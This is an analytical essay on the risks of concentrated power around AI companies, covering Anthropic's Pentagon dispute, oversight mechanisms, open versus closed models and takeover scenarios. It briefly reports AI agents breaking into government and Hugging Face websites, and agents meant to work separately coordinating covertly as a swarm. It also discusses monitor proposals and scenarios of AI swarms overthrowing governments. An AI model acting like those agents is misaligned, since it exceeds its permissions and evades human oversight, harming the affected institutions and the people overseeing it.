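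In a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda compares the AI companies to the British East India Company, which began as a trading business in 1600 and ended up governing much of India. It minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. During the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people, it raised taxes. Mukunda thinks something similar could be starting. He notes that at the last G7 summit, the countries' leaders sat with managers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and treated them as equals.

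Unlike the East India Company, the AI companies have no territory, tax revenue or soldiers, although Mukunda suggests that drones might make soldiers unnecessary. The parallel is closer in political influence. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned East India Company shares or took its money. Parliament passed laws to supervise the company in 1773 and 1784, but ended its rule over India only in 1858, after a rebellion. The government took those 85 years even though it was far stronger than the company and could have stopped it at any time.

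The Economist judges that AI's leading men are still far less powerful than Henry Ford or John D. Rockefeller were. This is clearly right if power means control of a market. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880, and Ford made more than half of America's cars in the early 1920s, while AI developers still overtake each other every few weeks. But Gates seems to mean something else by power. The head of an AI company with a modest market share can decide whether to release a model that is dangerously good at hacking, a kind of decision Rockefeller never had to make.

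### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030.

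Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 11% if they took cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

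The 18% is much less alarming than it sounds. A loss of more than $100 billion, less than a thousandth of world output, counted as a catastrophe. The category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so worries about inequality would have raised the same score as worries about dictators. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. The survey included no questions about particular executives and is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is good evidence that many specialists take the concentration of power about as seriously as AI weapons.

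The experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks, but these two groups also stand to gain the most power from one of them, power centralisation.

### Four kinds of power

The head of an AI company may have a lot of power over a product but very little over an election, so it helps to look at particular cases.

Power over products includes the power to refuse customers. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic chose to give up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those companies lost access to a very good model, but they could use another developer's. Competition limits this power, at least while several developers have similar models.

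Competition does much less to limit a company's control over information, because often only the company knows what its systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. For several weeks, the company knew more about the break-in than the government did. A few days after telling the government, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted this one.

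The best-documented case of AI money in an election is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Mukunda, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on it, and companies such as OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or their leaders, backed different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so much of the industry did not get the result it wanted. Mukunda thinks the spending worked anyway, because every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. He may be right, but this is hard to test, since a politician who drops a bill out of fear is unlikely to admit it.

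Control over how the military uses AI is the power a government is least willing to share. Anthropic tried to keep a little of that control in its contracts with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the two have been in a dispute over it since February 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms of use always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon was not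 worried about the limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought today's AI was too unreliable for such weapons, though he accepted that they might one day be vital and offered to help improve them. On surveillance, he objected that a promise to obey the law would not be enough because the law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

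The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Its suspicions grew when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

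On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stop its own contractors and other agencies from working with the company. Or it might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused two days later. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

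On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even on non-military work. Within hours, the Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her order relies heavily on the government's behaviour. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. It had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. Lin thought nobody would hold such talks with a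 company they believed to be a saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could try to ruin Anthropic. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case is about what an "adversary" might do to a system, while this one covers "any person". The majority held that Anthropic could be a risk without any bad motive, because it trains each new version of Claude and could train one to refuse tasks the Pentagon needed. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not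 for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that is open about its restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case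 Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree to hear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has overturned panels that sided with the executive.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not relying on Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an army can't plan around a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters, who can remove a president, have no say over Amodei. This case supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it doesn't justify telling thousands of contractors to cut all ties with the company.

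Anthropic's refusal did little to check the government, because the Pentagon could turn to other developers. Hegseth had told Amodei that none of them had ever raised such concerns. One company's refusal has little effect unless its competitors refuse too. The government's pressure did not work as intended either, since Anthropic kept both restrictions and most of its customers.

The Washington ruling could matter to every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. One proposed safeguard against AI-enabled coups is military AI that refuses illegal orders. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude a company for being able to build in such refusals.

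### Checks inside the companies

A company's owners and directors can normally dismiss its chief executive, but Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace any director who opposes him.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company was worth little without its staff, who also stood to make a lot of money from selling shares. Anthropic has a trust that can choose most of the company's directors. The trust's members own no shares in the company, which should make them more independent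 than ordinary shareholders, but this would not help them much if the staff sided with Amodei, as OpenAI's did with Altman.

Staff have sometimes stopped their employers from pursuing a project. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But staff who object to rushed work have had less success. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees warned managers that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Görgen, citing the New York Times, says they were told the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

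Staff could become less able to check the heads of AI companies just as the decisions become more important, because staff will be easier to replace once AI does more of the research.

### Checks from outside

Governments have created several new checks on AI companies, but not all of them can make a company do anything.

| Check | State in late 2026 | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September; voluntary | Nothing |
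| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Confirmed by an official to Reuters on 30 September | Documents and testimony; changes in behaviour only through a case or a settlement |
| European Union's AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August | Information, access to models for testing, withdrawal of a model from the EU market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
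| Illinois audit law | Enacted by the state | Audits of the developers it covers |

Under the accord, each company's outside auditor reports to an independent committee. According to Görgen, Zuckerberg explained that this committee is the company's own board, and no public authority receives the reports. At Meta, the auditor would therefore report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not say what they would be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a standards body since July. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. OpenAI's role in that decision is questionable because it left the Australian break-in off its list.

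The FTC can demand a company's internal documents, including ones that show what managers knew and when, and a court can enforce the demand. Forcing a company to change its behavior takes longer. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998 and won in 2000, but a year later an appeals court cancelled the order to split the company in two. Antitrust law also fits the present AI market poorly, because it is aimed mainly at firms that dominate their competitors, and no AI developer does yet.

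The EU has the strongest formal powers of the four. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) points out that Europe leads the world in digital regulation but depends on foreign companies for most of its AI. If the European Commission ordered an American model off the market, European businesses would lose it while competitors elsewhere kept it. The Commission can also impose fines, which would harm Europeans less, so companies probably have more reason to take that threat seriously.

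The effect of an audit law depends on details such as who chooses the auditor, who reads the report and what happens if the findings are bad. The Illinois law also faces opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some of the most useful checks on AI companies have needed no legal powers. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed. But outsiders can find only what leaves public traces. METR saw far more inside Anthropic, but only because the company let it in. A law could give auditors that kind of access without the company's permission.

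Congress could pass such a law for the whole country, and Gates has urged it to "get ready, get smart". The companies are helping to write the first drafts. The day before the accord, Amodei brought John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers need advice from people who understand the technology, but most of those people work for the companies the law would restrict.

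### Whether the government becomes the greater danger

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a new hearing, argues that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Henderson made much the same point in dissent. A government that can force an AI company to behave well can also force it to do the government's bidding. Because a government also has an army and police, it would need much less help than a company to take over the country. In nonplus's estimate, too, most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government.

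Governments may still have reason to oversee AI companies, but the risk depends on which powers they have. An official who can demand a company's test results or send in an auditor learns what the AI can do but doesn't gain control of it. Hegseth, by contrast, threatened to use the Defense Production Act in a way that would have put Claude to work on tasks its developer had refused. The power to inspect is therefore safer than the power to command, although a president could still abuse inspections by investigating only the companies that criticise him.

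Inspection alone would not be enough in an emergency. If a company lost control of an AI system and refused to shut it down, someone would need the power to force a shutdown. Congress could grant that power without granting the much broader power to decide what a working system does. It could also require a judge to approve any shutdown order within days.

This relies on judges who are willing to refuse a president, and they are least willing during a war. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the Pentagon's order while it considered Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A government that wanted to take control of an AI company would probably do so during a war.

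## Whether advanced AI is safer in few hands or in many

The fewer people control advanced AI, the more power each of them has over everyone else. Spreading it beyond one company or government would reduce that danger, but it would also let more people use AI to hack a hospital or design a disease.

"Many hands" can mean several competing developers, or it can mean millions of users who can each run and alter a powerful model. The difference matters a lot for weapons. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if an AI showed them how. The chance that at least one person would do it is 0.1% if 1,000 employees across five companies have unrestricted access to such an AI, and 63% if a million people do. So having five developers instead of one ends the monopoly and adds little to this danger, but publishing the model's parameters adds a lot.

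### The case for few hands

Having fewer developers in the race usually lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a single team with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on precautions. Security would also be easier, because a government would have fewer data centres to guard and fewer employees to vet.

A small number of developers can also refuse dangerous requests. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to hack all day, whatever its developer intended. He is nevertheless neutral about such models. Nobody knows how to control advanced AI yet, so he doesn't think hobbyists would undermine any control the big companies had. If the companies did learn to control it, their AI would still be about six months ahead of the open models, which would limit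 the danger of an open model taking over.

A six-month delay can help defenders. Dean Ball gives an example in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*: in October 2026, frontier AI systems found critical flaws in the software that runs the internet, and disclosing them let its maintainers start repairs. A delay would help much less against a new virus, because people's bodies can't be updated like software.

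### The case for many

Ramez Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. In an interview in November 2026, Naam compared AI to the printing press. Pope Alexander VI warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and said the Church had to control the presses. Less than 20 years later, Martin Luther used the presses to break the Church's hold on Germany. But unlike a printing press, AI can do things nobody told it to do, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

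His practical arguments are stronger. He expects competition and open-weight models to protect against monopoly, and he wants defenders everywhere to have good AI for securing their own systems. He expects break-ins to get worse at first, because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. Many of today's attackers use closed models after getting around their safeguards, so keeping models closed protects people less than it seems to. Still, a company can cut off an attacker it catches using its closed model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

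Naam would also like developers to have their AIs check other developers' AIs. This would help if one company's model noticed faults that another's missed. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate and acted as a swarm, according to the newspaper Mint. Having many AIs is therefore no protection if they cooperate. Those agents all came from OpenAI, so the incident isn't evidence against using checkers from different companies. But companies train their models in similar ways, and the models may share blind spots.

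Open weights may also spread power less widely than their supporters hope. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the earlier open-source software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Something similar could happen with AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop has about 16 gigabytes of memory, so most people would have to rent a copy from a company that could refuse them.

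The week Moonshot published Kimi K3, technology companies were signing an open letter in support of open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. *AI is Oil, Not God*, from the investment newsletter Not Boring, supports the letter but calls signing it selfish, because every signatory gains if OpenAI and Anthropic can't dominate the market. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to whoever runs the models. This self-interest makes the number of signatures weak evidence that open models are safe, though it doesn't refute the letter.

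Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, puts the burden of proof on people who would rather have a single, carefully designed AI. He says their fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. A reader, Rod Deyo, replied that variety isn't good in itself, and gave a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example. Naam's two futures also leave out most of what his opponents propose, since someone can want inspectors or fewer developers without wanting one AI to run the world.

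Asked what would change his mind, Naam said he would have to believe that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". He did not say how high a risk he would count as material. Singh reports in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. These are informed judgements, not measurements, so Naam can reasonably doubt them, but if he waits for proof, a takeover might be the first proof he gets.

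People can believe AI is dangerous without preferring to keep it in few hands. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Most people would still consider that a significant risk. Yet The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has given up on the world coordinating to make everyone use AI safely. He expects dangerous AI to appear whatever anyone does, and counts on large numbers of well-behaved AIs to deal with it.

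### Whether nuclear restraint needed more than one owner

In an article for Mint, the Cornell economist Kaushik Basu uses nuclear history to argue against an American monopoly on AI. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it used them in war, and he says that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had them too. He would like the United States to reach an agreement with China on AI, but thinks the United States has no reason to develop AI at full speed even if the two countries can't agree.

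The United States used no more atomic bombs in the four years that its monopoly lasted after the war, so restraint began before a second country had the bomb. The world still wasn't safe once the Soviet Union had it too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two countries came close to a nuclear war that could have killed far more people than the bombs of 1945. Fear of retaliation, luck and horror at what had happened to Hiroshima probably all helped to prevent that war, but it's impossible to tell from a single history how much each contributed.

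Even if Basu is right, his argument supports a few strong states that deter each other, not open-weight models for everyone. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Deterrence works best when the victim can identify the attacker and threaten its cities. A government often can't tell at first who has hacked it, and a terrorist group with an AI-designed virus has no cities to threaten.

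Basu worries more about a handful of very rich people using AI to set up a global dictatorship, and proposes a special tax on their wealth. The tax could weaken owners who had to sell shares to pay it, but a chief executive can direct a company's AI without owning much of the company.

### Three designs from Sam Altman

In October 2026 Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race to superintelligence could end, according to a 19 October report in The Information cited in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*. Other outlets' accounts all rely on that report and its unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm what he said.

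| Outcome | Who would hold the power | What could stop them abusing it |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency inspects advanced AI and monitors compute | Companies, within limits that governments set through the agency | Competitors, national laws and the other member governments |
| The leading developers merge into one laboratory or work under it | The laboratory's managers and the countries that host and fund it | Member governments, if they share control of the hardware |
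| One company shuts out all the others | The company's leaders | Its staff or its own government, if they act early |

Altman reportedly preferred the agency, which he modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI had proposed a similar one in 2023. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* quotes that proposal, which would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Inspectors could demand audits, test whether a system met safety standards and restrict how widely its developer used it.

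The IAEA is a limited model for an AI agency because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed let it inspect only civilian sites that they choose. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries themselves, above all the United States and China. The IAEA also has no means of its own to make countries comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

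Altman named the shared laboratory after Demis Hassabis, who had suggested an AI version of CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Developers in a single organisation would no longer need to race each other, though there would still be a race if China stayed out. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* points out that putting the best models, staff and chips in one organisation would itself concentrate power. CERN avoids this problem partly because it publishes its results and they can't be used to conquer a country. An AI laboratory that published everything would give up control of its models, but keeping them secret would make it the kind of central project that Forethought considers most dangerous for coups. Spreading the data centres over several member countries would help, because no one host could seize them all.

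OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) describes as a reduced version of Hassabis's idea. It seems closer to an inspection agency that the companies run themselves, since they would go on competing. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller rivals. Inc. Russia reports that the founders had still not agreed on important questions in October.

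In the outcome Altman called "terrible", one developer's AI improves itself until the company is rich and powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. He named this outcome after Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is misleading because Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky did use burning all the GPUs as an example of what a responsible developer might have to do to stop reckless ones. Once a company had this much power, nobody outside it could correct its leaders' mistakes. Its government could probably stop them early on, but would have to recognise the danger before the company's AI surpassed the government's.

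OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support. Meanwhile, Altman reportedly told staff that the company couldn't fall behind competitors, and that he had seen hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of AI development. Every company that reasons this way makes the outcome he called terrible a little more likely, even if its leaders would prefer inspectors.

### Oversight by a group of democracies

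Dario Amodei has suggested a middle course between control of AI by one government and control by the whole world. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give up his technology to the government, he said he might to "the right combination of governments". According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, he explained that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He was unsure about handing over the technology but favoured joint oversight by elected governments, which he said would take years to build.

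Sharing a decision can prevent a lot of abuse. If each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of supporting an abusive use of AI, the chance that at least three support it is less than 1%. A majority could still agree quickly to shut down a dangerous system if the need was obvious. But allies often make the same mistakes, and a vote means little if all the data centres are in one country and its president ignores the result. The arrangement would also leave out China, which would have no reason to trust it.

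Amodei's timing is a more immediate problem. He has written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year, long before the oversight he describes. Obsolete also objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all. The newsletter argues that nobody voted for it and nobody would. It is true that nobody has voted for it, but the claim that nobody would is a guess, since no country has held such a vote, and people might accept the risk for better medicine or out of fear of a rival. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar complaint about the open-weights letter and the letter calling for tools to slow AI down. The signatories disagree about who should have AI, but they all assume that development will continue.

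In Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred future, as Rodriguez describes it, democratic processes would decide what a handful of superintelligent AIs should care about, and countries would enforce an agreement by checking each other's chips. In September 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of this at 25–30%. There would be few AIs with many owners, but only if developers learned to give an AI the values that people had chosen.

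### Handing decisions to AI itself

In late 2026 the heads of AI companies began arguing about whether people should stay in charge at all. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* adds that Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang had spoken out against the idea.

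Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted AI to govern people. The case against autocracy, he wrote, "applies word for word against governance by AI" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). Like an AI, a dictator might decide faster than a parliament, but that would not make his rule legitimate. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it do whole tasks, such as designing a drug. CIOL reports that he accused rivals of talking about human agency for commercial and political reasons while selling products that automate more and more work. The main evidence against Anthropic is a slide, apparently from 2023, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei argues the opposite in his published essays, so the slide is better evidence of what some colleagues thought than of his own plans.

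Ball thinks the competitive pressure that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe could cause a handover even if nobody advocated it. In his OpenAI essay, the owners of a company whose AI outperforms its human managers have a strong reason to stop interfering, and so do their competitors. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes people ending up as thoughtless "approvers" of what AI has already decided.

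This complicates the case for many hands, because competition pushes the owners in Ball's example to give up control. A monopolist could keep people in charge without losing out to competitors, though nobody could force it to. Ball's own remedies have been criticised for putting AI in too few hands. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his lecture, says he would restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry.

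The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a stable plan for keeping humans in control, and sees no good alternative to refraining from building superintelligence. He discusses OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's proposal to use well-behaved AIs to monitor dangerous ones and stay ahead of them. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. It would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know how to set one.

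### A balance among several strong actors

Dean Ball favors an arrangement between monopoly and the widest possible spread of AI, in which several strong actors check each other and individuals have broad access to AI for almost everything. He compares it to the solar system, where planets and moons of very different sizes keep each other in orbit. Governments would act together only on a small category of serious risks, and as narrowly as possible. He thinks the world would be out of balance if any malicious person could easily harm millions, or if a few companies controlled the economy.

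Such a balance requires AI progress to be gradual enough for others to respond. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, expects it to be. He argues that no new model will bring a decisive advantage, because models are so expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. That describes the past well, but an intelligence explosion would break the pattern and might leave others only months to react.

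The weaker actors would also have to act together to counter a leader. If one actor has 40% of the world's AI capability and four others have 15% each, the four can outweigh the leader with 60%. But if the leader wins over one of them, its side has 55%. The others would need to know that the leader was pulling ahead, which requires inspections or very good spies. They would also need chips that the leader couldn't cut off.

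Even a stable balance of power might do little for anyone outside it. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. A few AI powers could make a similar deal at the expense of countries or citizens without comparable AI.
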